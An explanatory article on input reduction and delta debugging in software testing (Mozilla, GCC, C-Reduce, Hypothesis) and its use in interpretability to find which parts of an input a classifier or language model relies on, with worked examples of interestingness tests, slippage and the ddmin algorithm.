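# Minimal inputs that reveal model behaviour: input reduction in software testing and in interpretability

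## What it means to reduce an input

Input reduction is a way to find which part of an input matters. It starts with an input that makes a program or model do something, such as crash or give a particular answer, and removes pieces as long as the behaviour persists. The remaining input is often a small fraction of the original. Software testers use this method to simplify bug reports. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, use nearly the same method to find which parts of an input a model relies on.

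The push to automate it came from a backlog at Mozilla, the open-source web browser project behind Netscape 6. In July 1999, its engineers had more bug reports than they could work through. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, write that more than 370 open reports had not been simplified. But according to the original call for volunteers, preserved in Linux Today's *The Gecko BugAThon 300*, four engineers had 371 open bugs between them, 300 of which still needed a simple test case. Volunteers who simplified five bugs were invited to the launch party, and those who simplified twenty got a T-shirt signed by the engineers. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, quote a line from the call saying that one volunteer stayed up until 5:40 in the morning and simplified 18 bugs on the first night.

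The work needed patience but no C++ programming. A later version of the call, Mozilla's *The Gecko BugAThon*, tells volunteers to save the web page that triggers the bug, open it in a text editor and cut whatever looks unrelated to the bug. They reload the page every few minutes to check whether the bug is still there, and can stop when any further cut makes it disappear. The engineers wanted this because, as Zeller and Hildebrandt explain, a bug report has to be specific enough for someone else to recreate the failure, but the test case should be as simple as possible. Simple test cases also make duplicate reports easier to spot, since many reports differ only in details unrelated to the fault.

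Once a program can check for the bug, a computer can reduce the input automatically. Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm, ddmin, reduced an 896-line web page that crashed Mozilla when printed to the single tag `<SELECT>`. They believed that almost nobody had automated the task before, and named one exception, a system that simplified database queries it had generated itself. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes another, a tool at the computer maker Digital that shortened a C program, recompiled it, and kept the change if the compiler still crashed. It typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often taking 10,000 or more compilations.

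### The parts of a reduction and the plainest loop

Every reduction has a starting input that shows the behaviour and a way of dividing that input into removable units, such as characters, words, lines or pixels. An interestingness test automatically checks whether a smaller input still shows the behaviour. The reducer is the program that proposes smaller inputs, called candidates, and keeps those that pass. Many authors call the interestingness test an oracle, and Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* lists minimization, shrinking and delta debugging as other words for the whole process.

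Suppose a calendar program crashes on the entry *remind me to call Ana tomorrow*. Its owner doesn't know that it crashes on any entry containing both *call* and *tomorrow*. The units are the six words, and the interestingness test runs the program and reports whether it crashed. The simplest reducer removes one word and runs the test. If the program still crashes, the reducer leaves the word out; otherwise, it puts the word back. It then moves on to the next word.

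| Word taken out | Candidate | Crash? | What the reducer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| remind | me to call Ana tomorrow | yes | leaves it out |
| me | to call Ana tomorrow | yes | leaves it out |
| to | call Ana tomorrow | yes | leaves it out |
| call | Ana tomorrow | no | puts it back |
| Ana | call tomorrow | yes | leaves it out |
| tomorrow | call | no | puts it back |

After six tests, only *call tomorrow* remains. The reducer uses no information about calendars or why the program crashes. The essay *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* treats this as the key to the method's success, because the same reducer works on any text file.

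One pass is not always enough. A reducer cannot remove a variable's declaration while a later line still uses the variable, but it can once that line is gone. In the same essay, the one-at-a-time loop cuts a C program from 78 lines to 54 in under ten seconds. Returning to the first line after every successful removal cuts three more lines but takes almost ten times as long. Reducers therefore usually repeat the pass until it removes nothing. The search is greedy (it takes each improvement as it finds it) and local (each candidate is a small change to the current best). Trail of Bits point out that almost all reducers follow some variant of this loop, and that the hard part is choosing which candidates to try.

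### Three meanings of "minimal"

When the loop stops, the result is minimal in one sense, and it is easy to read more into the word than the loop has earned. There are three senses to keep apart:

- A reduced input is **1-minimal** if removing any single remaining unit makes the behaviour disappear.
- It is **subset-minimal** if removing any combination of the remaining units, whether one or several, makes the behaviour disappear.
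- It is **smallest** if no other selection of units from the starting input shows the behaviour with fewer members.

Zeller and Hildebrandt call a subset-minimal input a local minimum and a smallest one a global minimum.

The three differ when two units can only be removed together. Suppose the calendar program also rejects any entry with an unmatched bracket before it can crash, and suppose the word *midnight* crashes it too. The entry is now *( call tomorrow ) midnight*, which has five units if each bracket counts as one. A reducer that works backwards from the end removes *midnight* first, because *call* and *tomorrow* are enough for a crash. It then can't remove any other single unit, because the program rejects the entry if either bracket is missing and doesn't crash if either word is missing.

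| Result | 1-minimal? | Subset-minimal? | Smallest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( call tomorrow ) | yes | no, both brackets can go at once | no |
| call tomorrow | yes | yes | no |
| midnight | yes | yes | yes |

A reducer that works forwards from the first bracket reaches yet another result, *( ) midnight*, which is also 1-minimal. So the order of the attempts affects both how much is left and which trigger the owner sees.

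1-minimal and subset-minimal are equivalent if the test is monotone, meaning that adding units to a candidate that passes never makes it fail. If a 1-minimal input contained a smaller selection that also passed, adding back all but one of the missing units would give a candidate that still passes. But that candidate is the 1-minimal input with one unit removed, which fails by definition, so no such selection can exist. Brackets break the assumption that the test is monotone, because *call tomorrow* crashes the program but *( call tomorrow* does not.

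The main reason to settle for 1-minimality, the weakest of the three, is that it takes far fewer tests. Checking that an input of *n* units is 1-minimal takes *n* tests, one for each unit. Checking by testing alone that it is subset-minimal takes 2ⁿ − 2 tests, because a reducer has to try every selection of the units except none and all of them. For 20 units, that is 20 tests against 1,048,574. Finding the smallest input takes even more, because the reducer has to search the selections of the whole starting input. MacIver (2019), in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction*, calls perfect reduction "basically impossible" for this reason, and adds that testers can do without it, since even a mediocre reducer saves them work.

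A 1-minimal result can still be very large. In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) took a 95.4 KiB C program that crashes an old version of the GCC compiler and reduced it byte by byte. After 232,803 tests, the reducer stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace, because no single byte could be removed without losing the crash. Their own tool, which can remove matched pairs such as brackets in one step, reduced the same program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests. Deleting a pair of matching braces was already one of the 23 transformations in McKeeman's tool.

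Minimality also depends on the choice of units. In a smaller example, Kumbhakern and Gopinath reduce a 49-byte fragment of C. The reducer stops at 36 bytes when the units are single bytes, and at 34 when they are whole names, numbers and symbols. The 34-byte result is 1-minimal over those larger units but not over bytes, because it contains the number 100, which could lose a digit without affecting the crash.

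### From crashes to models

The loop also works for behaviours that are not faults. In *Cause reduction*, Groce, Alipour and colleagues (2015) treat a test case as the cause of any effect of interest, and divide its components into those necessary for the effect and those that are accidental. Trail of Bits, for example, shrink a passing test while requiring the shorter version to run all the same code. A model's answer is another effect that can be studied in this way.

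A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as *positive* or *negative* for a film review. Classifiers often give each category a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a high score does not guarantee that the answer is right. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The text it receives is called the prompt. The model continues the prompt by computing a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

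Sampling temperature controls how the model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to its computed probabilities. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between these probabilities, and higher temperatures narrow them. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single run is not enough to establish whether a candidate shows the behaviour.

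For models, "the part that matters" can mean either a sufficient set or a contrastive set. A sufficient set is a set of units that keeps the behaviour when the rest are removed. A contrastive set is a set of units whose change alone can make the behaviour disappear. Suppose a classifier calls the review *a superb cast and a delightful script* positive, and would do so with either adjective alone. *Superb* and *delightful* are then each a sufficient set. Neither is a contrastive set, because both adjectives must change to turn the answer negative. A reducer that ends on *superb* has found one sufficient set, but its output doesn't show that *delightful* would also have been enough.

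In that definition, "removed" can mean either deleted or replaced. A tester can delete a line from a file, but a pixel in an image can only be replaced with another value, and a word in a sentence can be either deleted or swapped for another. *Superb* may be sufficient when the other words are deleted, but not when the word before it is replaced with *hardly*. Some researchers therefore call a set sufficient only if it keeps the behaviour whatever replaces the rest of the input, which is a much stricter requirement than passing one test.

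A reduced input helps a tester find the cause of a failure. Trail of Bits give an example in which a randomly generated sequence of 16 file-system operations ended in corruption. In about two seconds and 163 runs, their reducer cut the sequence to two operations, which schedule a device reset for the fourth write and then create a file. From those two operations, a developer knows roughly where to look, and can confirm the diagnosis by fixing the code and rerunning the test. MacIver writes that every feature of a reduced case is "in some way essential", provided the developer knows what kinds of detail the reducer could remove.

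An interpretability researcher who reduces a review to *superb* uses that word as evidence of what the model relies on when it reads the full review. Unlike in software testing, there may be no fault to repair. The researcher's claim also goes beyond the test, which shows only how the model responds to the shortened text. Evidence is needed to tell whether locating a fault and finding what a model relies on are the same activity or two activities that use the same reduction loop.

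## Defining the behaviour that must survive

The interestingness test determines what the reduced input can show. A loose test accepts many behaviours and usually leaves very little of the input, sometimes too little to show the intended behaviour. Making the test stricter preserves more of the behaviour but usually also more of the input.

### From any crash to the exact output

Suppose the owner of the calendar program types *at noon tomorrow remind me to call Ana*. The program still crashes with the message "bad date" on any entry containing both *call* and *tomorrow*, and with the message "no day" on any entry containing *remind* but no day. The owner has written a new version that never crashes. It files the entry under *phone calls* with a confidence of 0.97, adds a call to Ana Ruiz at 12:00 the next day, and prints a confirmation. The old version stores the name *Ana* as typed, while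 the new one adds her surname, but this difference is harmless.

The owner can now write at least seven interestingness tests. For each test, the same word-by-word reducer starts from the first word and repeats its pass as needed.

| What a candidate must do to pass | Reduced input | Why the reducer stops there |
|---|---|---|
| crash the old version in any way | remind | a reminder without a day crashes it |
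| crash the old version with "bad date" | tomorrow call | this crash needs both words |
| get different results from the two versions | Ana | only the new version adds the surname |
| get the label *phone calls* from the new version | call | this word alone gives the label |
| get that label with a confidence of at least 0.9 | call Ana | *call* alone scores 0.7 |
| put the same event in the calendar | noon tomorrow call Ana | the event needs a time, a day and a person |
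| print exactly the same confirmation | noon tomorrow remind call Ana | without *remind*, the wording changes |

*Remind* crashes the old version with the wrong message, and *Ana* doesn't crash anything. Testers looking for a particular crash therefore usually check its message. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes such a test for Mopsa, a static analyser (a program that looks for errors in source code without running it). The candidate must compile without errors, and Mopsa must stop with the same internal error as before. Comparing the error's name and message was enough in practice, and the reductions took less than 12 hours, so the developers could run them overnight. But a message can be too specific. If it includes a line number, deleting an earlier line changes the number, and the test rejects a candidate that still triggers the same bug.

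Some bugs produce a wrong answer and no message. If nobody knows the right answer, a tester can run two systems on the same input and look for a difference, which McKeeman called differential testing. *Csmith testing* (2012), from the developers of the static analyser Frama-C, explains that if two compilers translate the same well-defined program and the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Mopsa's developers apply the idea to a single analyser by reducing programs on which two of its configurations contradict each other, which typically happens when only one configuration includes the faulty component.

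The weakness of these tests is that they accept any difference, as with Ana's surname. In *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, a C program prints different values in its slow and fast configurations. The test requires the slow configuration to keep printing the original, correct value and the fast one to print something else, which makes the reducer much less likely to end on an unrelated difference.

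For a classifier, the loosest useful test is that the label stays the same. With two categories, the confidence can then fall from 0.97 to just over 0.5, so the other label may score almost as high on the reduced input. Requiring a minimum confidence prevents this, but the result depends on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the calendar entry would shrink to *call*.

Asking for an equivalent output requires a rule about which differences to ignore. The calendar's owner cares about the event and can ignore the wording of the confirmation. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It uses language models to translate programs from COBOL, a business language from the 1960s, into C, and counts a stray space or a leading zero in the output as an error. A language model's free-text output can vary between runs, and another model may have to judge whether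 two answers mean the same thing.

### Behaviours that are not failures

The last four tests in the table don't require a failure. Groce and colleagues call reduction with such tests cause reduction, and they change only the check for a failure in Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm. In their smallest example, the effect to preserve is a compiler optimisation that computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result. The starting program is a short C function that uses `a * 40` twice. The reducer removes an unused variable and an unused argument and shortens 40 to 4 and 161 to 1, and the compiler still logs that it applied the optimisation.

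Their main application is code coverage, the set of statements in a program that a test causes to run. If c(t) is that set for a test t, a candidate passes when

c(original) ⊆ c(candidate)

so it may run extra statements but can't lose any. Groce and colleagues tried this on 13,323 random tests of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's engine for running JavaScript. Each test had 1,000 units of roughly one line. They also reduced the tests under a looser coverage condition, and reduced the 1,631 failing tests in the ordinary way.

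| What had to survive | Average number of units left |
|---|---|
| every statement the test ran | about 123 |
| every function the test ran | 27.6 |
| the same failure output (failing tests only) | 1.86 |

The tests reduced to preserve statement coverage ran in 3,567 seconds in total, down from 14,255. All the failing tests still failed, although the coverage condition didn't require it. The estimated number of distinct faults they revealed rose from 22 to 43. Groce and colleagues are cautious about this increase because they counted faults by looking for the later code changes that made each test pass, and the developers had often fixed one bug in several steps.

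The failing tests, cut to fewer than two units each, were far less useful for finding other faults. On a version of SpiderMonkey from two months later, they revealed an estimated 7 faults, compared with 20 for the original tests and 36 for tests reduced to preserve statement coverage. Part of the gap arose because only 1,019 of the failing tests remained after Groce and colleagues removed duplicates. But a reducer that has to preserve only one failure can also delete anything that might have exposed another.

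A test can also reject candidates that make some other measure worse. The essay on test-case reducers describes a crash whose trace, a log of the instructions executed, was still 40,000 lines long after the input was reduced. Its author changed the test to reject any candidate with a longer trace than the shortest one so far. The new reduced input was slightly larger, but its trace was only about 10,100 lines, and the author found the bug within half an hour.

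### Pairs of inputs on either side of a change

Reduction holds a behaviour fixed and shrinks the input. A tester can also search for the places where the behaviour changes, by looking for two inputs that are close together and have very different outputs. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, named this boundary value exploration. The year before, Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, had proposed a score for such pairs, modelled on the derivative in calculus:

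score(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

P(a) is the program's output for input a, d_out is the distance between two outputs, and d_in is the distance between two inputs. A high score means that a small change in the input makes a large change in the output.

In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022) work through the score for a function that converts a byte count into readable text. They measure input distance as the difference between the two inputs, and output distance as the difference in the number of characters between the two resulting texts.

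| Inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99948 and 99949 | 99.9 kB and 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99949 and 99951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99949 and 99950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair 99949 and 99950 locates the boundary exactly, because no closer pair gives these two outputs. One of their search methods finds such pairs by taking larger and larger steps from a starting number until the output changes, then narrowing the gap. One pair they found gives "1000.0 EB" on one side and an error on the other, because the function has no letters for larger units.

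The choice of distance affects the results much as the choice of interestingness test does. Comparing outputs by length misses the change from "1.9 kB" to "2.0 kB". Dobslaw and colleagues also tried the share of distinct characters that two outputs don't have in common, which detects it. The step from "999.9 MB" to "1.0 GB" scores higher than the step from "9B" to "10B" by length (2 versus 1), but lower by characters (0.63 versus 0.75).

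The difference between the two inputs in a boundary pair resembles a contrastive set, since changing only that difference changes the behaviour. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) describes an email checker that accepts *a.b* before the @ sign but rejects *a..b*. Even a very close pair can need explaining. In the same study, 27 software professionals rated explanations of 20 pairs written by the language model GPT-4.1. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% negative. One explanation was rated poorly because the model had made something up.

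### Why the empty input must fail

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes simplification as minimising the difference between the failing input and an empty one. This makes sense only if the empty input doesn't show the behaviour. If it does, the behaviour doesn't depend on any part of the input, and a reducer can remove everything and return an empty input.

With programs, a test that accepts an empty input is often mistaken. For instance, a test that looks for the absence of a success message may pass on an empty file. Shrink Ray, a general-purpose reducer, checks whether the test accepts an empty input, and an essay on test-case reducers describes hitting this check "worryingly often".

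A classifier normally gives every input some label, so even an empty input can pass the test the researcher intended. Suppose a film-review classifier labels an empty text positive with a confidence of 0.62, perhaps because most reviews in its training data were positive. If the only condition is that the label stays positive, the reducer can remove every word of *a superb cast and a delightful script*. The empty result shows the model's default answer but not how *superb* or *delightful* affects it. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 prevents this here, because the reducer must then keep enough words to raise the confidence well above 0.62. For an image, the researcher should check whether the test passes on the blank picture that remains when every pixel has its replacement value.

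A failing input that shrinks to almost nothing can occasionally reveal a real bug. Entin and colleagues report that when an input for a program translated from COBOL shrinks to an empty string or a single character, the usual cause is that COBOL gives variables a starting value automatically. In their example, a program reads two strings and prints *foo* if they are equal. With no input, the COBOL version prints *foo* because both variables start with the same value, but a C translation that doesn't set them may behave differently. This bug doesn't depend on what the user typed, so a developer should look for it in how the program sets up its variables.

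### Validity: candidates that prove nothing

A candidate that passes the test is still worthless as evidence if the test doesn't make sense for that input. Regehr, Chen and colleagues call this the test-case validity problem in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (2012). Their example is a program that declares a variable x, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. Compiler A correctly produces 3, but compiler B has a bug and produces something else. The test accepts any program for which the two compilers produce different results.

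At some point, the reducer deletes the line that sets x to 2. The program now returns x + 1 for an x that has no value, and the candidate passes if the compilers still disagree. But this is undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard places no requirements on what happens, so compilers can disagree without either having a bug. GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, do give different results for this program. Because a reducer builds each candidate from the last one that passed, it is likely to stay with invalid programs from then on.

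Regehr and colleagues consider also requiring that neither compiler warns about an unset variable. That would probably work for this program, but compilers can't reliably detect unset variables in more complicated code, and the standard describes 190 other kinds of undefined behaviour.

Regehr's blog post *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* shows the effect on a real bug. An old version of Clang mistranslated GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. When the test included an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour, the reducer cut 800 KB of C to just under 4 KB. Without the interpreter, the result was only 1 KB, but that program wrote to memory outside one of its data structures, so its misbehaviour was not evidence of a compiler bug. Regehr considers this "roughly 100% likely" when the test ignores undefined behaviour. Two lighter checkers that come with the compiler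 were not enough, because the reducer kept introducing errors they missed.

The starting input has to pass the validity check too. Frama-C (2013) gives the example of a C file that fails a compiler's strictest checks, so a tester can't require its reduced version to pass them. MacIver avoids much of the difficulty in Hypothesis, a testing library that generates its own inputs, because its reducer proposes only inputs that the generator could have produced. If the generator can produce invalid inputs, the user can rule them out by adding a condition to the test.

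How much an input's validity matters depends on the behaviour being preserved. A compiler shouldn't crash even on a faulty program, so an invalid candidate can still expose a crash bug, but a wrong result is evidence of a bug only if the program has a correct result. Classifiers give less warning of invalid input than compilers do. A film-review model will label *superb the and* without any sign of a problem, so the researcher has to decide whether such fragments count as reviews.

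### Slippage: the right result for the wrong reason

A valid candidate can also pass for a different reason than the original did. This is called slippage, and it happened when the any-crash test reduced the calendar entry to *remind*. *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, by Holmes, Groce and Alipour, defines it as a reduction that turns a test detecting one set of faults into a test detecting a different set. MacIver attributes it to interestingness tests that are too broad. According to Regehr's post *Reducers are Fuzzers*, it happens all the time with segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program trying to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Many unrelated bugs end in such a crash.

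Slippage can be especially harmful when no human looks at the reduced input. In the COBOL project, a language model translates a program, the system compares the translation with the original on many inputs, and the model then tries to repair the translation using the inputs that failed. Entin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a short made-up program that crashes on *abc* in one branch, crashes on *ab* in another, and handles *a* correctly. If any crash counts, the reducer shortens *abc* to *ab* and stops. The model then gets no evidence of the bug in the *abc* branch and may repair only the *ab* branch.

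Their remedy is to give the model the full inputs in the first rounds of repair and then, before the last round, to reduce only the inputs that still fail. Reduction helps at that stage. With GPT-4o-mini as the translator, the programs passed 71.8% of the final checks on average, compared with 58.6% when the last round used unreduced inputs. The three other models also improved. These figures don't show how much slippage the delay prevents, because they compare late reduction only with no reduction.

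A narrower test deals with the cause more directly. In Hypothesis, MacIver requires the reduced input to produce the same type of error from the same line of code. The two crashes in the COBOL example are on different lines, so this test would have rejected *ab*. Hypothesis also records every successful reduction. If the reducer slips to a second bug and a developer fixes that bug, the next run replays the recorded steps and resumes from where the slip occurred.

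Estimates of how often slippage happens vary widely. Holmes and colleagues planted pairs of faults in a small Python program and found slippage in about 8% of the reduced tests, though the rate was as high as 83% for some pairs. In SpiderMonkey, slippage affected 3 of 113 tests (2.7%). An earlier study of SpiderMonkey had estimated 23%. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's much more aggressive reducer, which could also remove single characters and rewrite code. If they are right, more aggressive reducers need stricter tests. For Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) lists slippage among the main challenges in building a reducer.

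When no test can distinguish two faults, a tester can produce several reduced inputs from the same original. Holmes and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first goes back to the original, removes some of the units that appear in the first reduced input, and reduces again, which forces a different result. The second repeats the reduction ten times in random order. In the small program, the first method recovered the lost fault in 56% of cases on average and the second in 33%. In SpiderMonkey, the first recovered none of the three lost faults and the second recovered one. Slippage can also be useful, since it sometimes uncovers a fault that the original test didn't reveal. The 113 original SpiderMonkey tests revealed 8 distinct faults, ordinary reduction left 7, and the random-order method found 10.

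### Writing a test and trying it out

Most interestingness tests are short scripts that ask a series of yes-or-no questions and accept a candidate only if every answer is yes. For a mistranslated program, *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* includes questions about whether the compiled programs finish in time and whether their results differ in a way that points to the compiler. A workable procedure is:

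1. Describe the behaviour narrowly enough to exclude others. For a crash, use the type of error and its place in the code. For a disagreement, require one system to keep giving the correct answer. For a classifier, use the label and a minimum confidence.
2. Add a validity check. Put slow checks last, so that most bad candidates fail before reaching them.
3. Set a time limit, because deleting a line such as `i -= 1` can leave a program running forever. The essay on test-case reducers suggests 1.5 to 2 times the original running time, or a second or two for very fast programs.
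4. Run the test on the starting input, which must pass, and on the empty input, which must fail.
5. Collect a few other inputs that show the behaviour and a few that don't, including one with a different failure. Correct the test until it sorts them all properly.
6. After the reduction, check by hand why the result passes. If the reason is wrong, add that input to the negative cases, tighten the test and start again.

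Four extra inputs to the calendar program are enough to show the problems with the looser tests. The owner wants to find the "bad date" crash and tries three of the tests from the start of the section.

| Entry | Should it pass? | Any crash | "Bad date" crash | Versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at noon tomorrow remind me to call Ana | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| call Ben tomorrow | yes | passes | passes | passes |
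| remind Ben | no | passes | fails | passes |
| lunch with Ana | no | fails | fails | passes |
| (empty) | no | fails | fails | fails |

All three tests handle the starting entry and the empty entry correctly, so step 4 alone would have missed the problem. The any-crash test gives the wrong result on *remind Ben*, and the test that compares versions is wrong on both *remind Ben* and *lunch with Ana*. The owner can therefore discard these two tests before running any reductions.

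## Delta debugging step by step

Once a reducer has a reliable test, it must choose which candidates to try. Removing one line at a time from an 896-line web page takes at least 896 tests, even if only one line matters. Zeller and Hildebrandt's ddmin (minimizing delta debugging) tries to remove large pieces first, and smaller ones only when that fails.

ddmin sorts its runs into three outcomes. A candidate *fails* if the program fails in the way the tester is looking for, and *passes* if the program works. It is *unresolved* if neither happens, for example because the candidate doesn't compile or crashes the program somewhere else. The words describe the program, so they run opposite to those for an interestingness test: a candidate that fails is one the reducer keeps. At the start, the full input has to fail and the empty input has to pass.

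### The four rules

ddmin splits the current input into *n* parts of roughly equal size, starting with *n* = 2. The complement of a part is the current input without that part.

1. Reduce to subset: test each part by itself. If one fails, it becomes the current input, and *n* goes back to 2.
2. Reduce to complement: otherwise, test each complement. If one fails, it becomes the current input, and *n* drops by 1 (but never below 2).
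3. Increase granularity: otherwise, if any part has more than one unit, double *n*, up to the number of units, and start again from rule 1.
4. Otherwise, stop.

ddmin tests both parts and complements because they have opposite strengths. A small part removes most of the input at once but is unlikely to contain everything the failure needs. A large complement is more likely to fail but removes little.

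The drop from *n* to *n* − 1 keeps the pieces the same size. Suppose ddmin has split the input into 32 parts and finds that it can remove the 30th. It has already tested each of the remaining 31 parts alone. If it has stored those results, it can go straight on to removing other parts of that size. If it went back to two parts, it would have to go through 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts before it reached pieces that small again.

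### A worked example

Zeller and Hildebrandt illustrate the rules with an input of eight units. A candidate fails if it contains units 1, 7 and 8, passes if it contains none of them, and is unresolved if it contains only some of them. The table leaves out tests that Zeller and Hildebrandt mark as repeats.

| Current input | *n* | Candidates and outcomes | Tests | What ddmin does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
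| 12345678 | 2 | 1234 unresolved, 5678 unresolved | 2 | doubles *n* |
| 12345678 | 4 | 12 unresolved, 34 passes, 56 passes, 78 unresolved, 345678 unresolved, 125678 fails | 6 | drops 3 and 4 |
| 125678 | 3 | 5678 unresolved, 1278 fails | 2 | drops 5 and 6 |
| 1278 | 2 | no new ones | 0 | doubles *n* |
| 1278 | 4 | 1 unresolved, 2 passes, 7 unresolved, 8 unresolved, 278 unresolved, 178 fails | 6 | drops 2 |
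| 178 | 3 | 78 unresolved, 18 unresolved, 17 unresolved | 3 | stops |

Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 different tests, but only 17 are distinct, because 5678 and 78 each appear twice. The plain one-at-a-time loop would need only nine tests on this input. ddmin needs fewer tests than the loop when the input is long and few of its units matter.

ddmin is slow on this example because the units that matter are far apart. If unit 7 alone caused the failure, ddmin would find it in five tests (1234, 5678, 56, 78 and 7), since one half would always fail. Here, both halves are unresolved, so ddmin has to double *n* and test more candidates, each of which would remove fewer units. An unresolved candidate removes nothing, just like a passing one, and Hildebrandt and Zeller point out that ddmin makes no distinction between the two.

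### Why the result is 1-minimal but may not be the smallest

The proof of 1-minimality is short:

- The current input always fails, because ddmin only ever replaces it with a candidate that fails.
- ddmin stops only when every part is a single unit. Each complement is then the current input minus one unit.
- It also stops only if none of these complements fails, so the input is 1-minimal.

ddmin always reaches this point, because every rule before the last either shrinks the input or makes the parts smaller. The proof does assume that a candidate gives the same outcome every time.

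The proof of 1-minimality uses only the complements, so a reducer can skip rule 1 and still get a 1-minimal result, as Vince (2024) notes in *Enhancements of Automated Test Case Reduction*. Testing a part alone can remove much of the input at once, but this rarely works with program code, because the middle of a program is seldom valid by itself. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* attributes the speed of a probabilistic variant of ddmin to skipping such tests and repeated ones.

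Finding the smallest failing input of *N* units can take almost 2ᴺ tests, because the outcome of testing one candidate does not determine the outcome for any other. Even if a reducer has tested all but one of the smaller candidates and none has failed, the last one might still fail, which would make it the smallest failing input. For an 896-line page, the number of candidates has 270 digits.

A 1-minimal result can also point to the wrong part of the input. Zeller and Hildebrandt imagine a program that fails when an HTML tag is opened but never closed, and give it the input `<A></A><B>`. The program fails because `<B>` is never closed. But if ddmin splits the input after `<A>`, that first part also fails, and ddmin returns it, even though `</A>` closes `<A>` in the original input. To detect this by testing alone, a reducer might have to try putting back every combination of the units it removed.

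### How many tests ddmin needs

In the best case, one unit causes the failure and every candidate that contains it fails. ddmin then does a binary search with at most two tests for each halving, so an input of *N* units takes at most 2 log₂ *N* tests. For a million characters, that is about 40 tests.

Zeller and Hildebrandt calculate the worst case as *N*² + 3*N* tests by adding two phases. In the first, no candidate fails until every part is a single unit, which takes up to 4*N* tests. In the second, ddmin removes one unit at a time, and only the last complement it tries each time fails, which takes another *N*² − *N* tests.

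The two phases can't occur together. Removing units one by one from the end would eventually leave the first half of the input, and ddmin's first test has already shown that this half doesn't cause the failure. The formula is therefore best read as an upper bound. For some inputs, though, the number of tests does grow with the square of the input's length. One example is a program in which every second line is essential to the crash and each nonessential line uses a value set by the previous nonessential line. Any two neighbouring lines include an essential one, so ddmin can only remove lines one at a time, starting with the last nonessential line and working backwards. If it starts again from the top after each removal, it repeats almost all of its failed attempts.

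A large result is also expensive, because ddmin has to test the removal of every remaining unit before it can stop.

### The Mozilla, GCC and random-input runs

The steps in the Mozilla bug report that Zeller and Hildebrandt chose were to open the bug database's search page, print it to a file with two margins set to .50, and then do the same again. They recorded the session as 711 events, 95 of which were user actions such as key presses and mouse movements. In 82 tests and 21 minutes, ddmin cut the 95 actions to 3: press P while holding Alt, press the mouse button on *Print*, and release it. The bug occurred without the margin changes or the second printing.

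They then reduced the page itself. ddmin needed 57 tests to cut its 896 lines to one:

`<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`

For 896 lines, the worst case is 805,504 tests. The two reductions together took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer. Another 26 tests, with characters as the units, reduced the input to `<SELECT>`. Hildebrandt and Zeller had done this last step by hand in their first paper and apologised for it in a footnote. The page contained several `SELECT` tags, and ddmin returned one of them.

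The GCC compiler was harder to work with because removing characters from a C program usually makes it invalid. The starting program had 755 characters. Two tests brought it down to 188, but ddmin took another 731 tests to reach 77. It shortened even the function name *mult* to *t*. The whole run took about half a minute.

GCC crashed only when optimising the program, so Hildebrandt and Zeller also looked for optimisation options that would prevent the crash. With all 31 documented options switched on, the crash disappeared. They made the options the units and reversed the test, so that ddmin kept a set of options if GCC worked. After seven tests, ddmin had found one option that prevented the crash. They removed it from the list, and ddmin found a second after another seven tests. With the remaining 29 options, GCC crashed again.

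Zeller and Hildebrandt also fed 16 random inputs of 1,000 to 1,000,000 characters to six Unix programs. Of the 96 runs, 42 ended in a crash. ddmin needed 24 tests to cut a million-character input for the graphics program CRTPLOT to a single character. FLEX, a tool for generating text scanners, crashes when it gets too many characters in a row, so ddmin couldn't reduce its input below 2,121 characters. On the million-character input, ddmin reached 2,122 characters after 494 tests, then used more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character and confirm that the rest had to stay.

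In these runs, any crash counted as a failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt repeated them with a stricter test that also compared the backtrace, the chain of function calls active at the time of the crash. For one 1,000-character input to NROFF, a text formatter, the result grew from 2 characters to 60, because the two-character version had triggered a different failure from the original input. For FLEX, the result grew to 6,749 characters and the number of tests rose to between 34,450 and 37,454, which takes about an hour at about 0.1 seconds per test.

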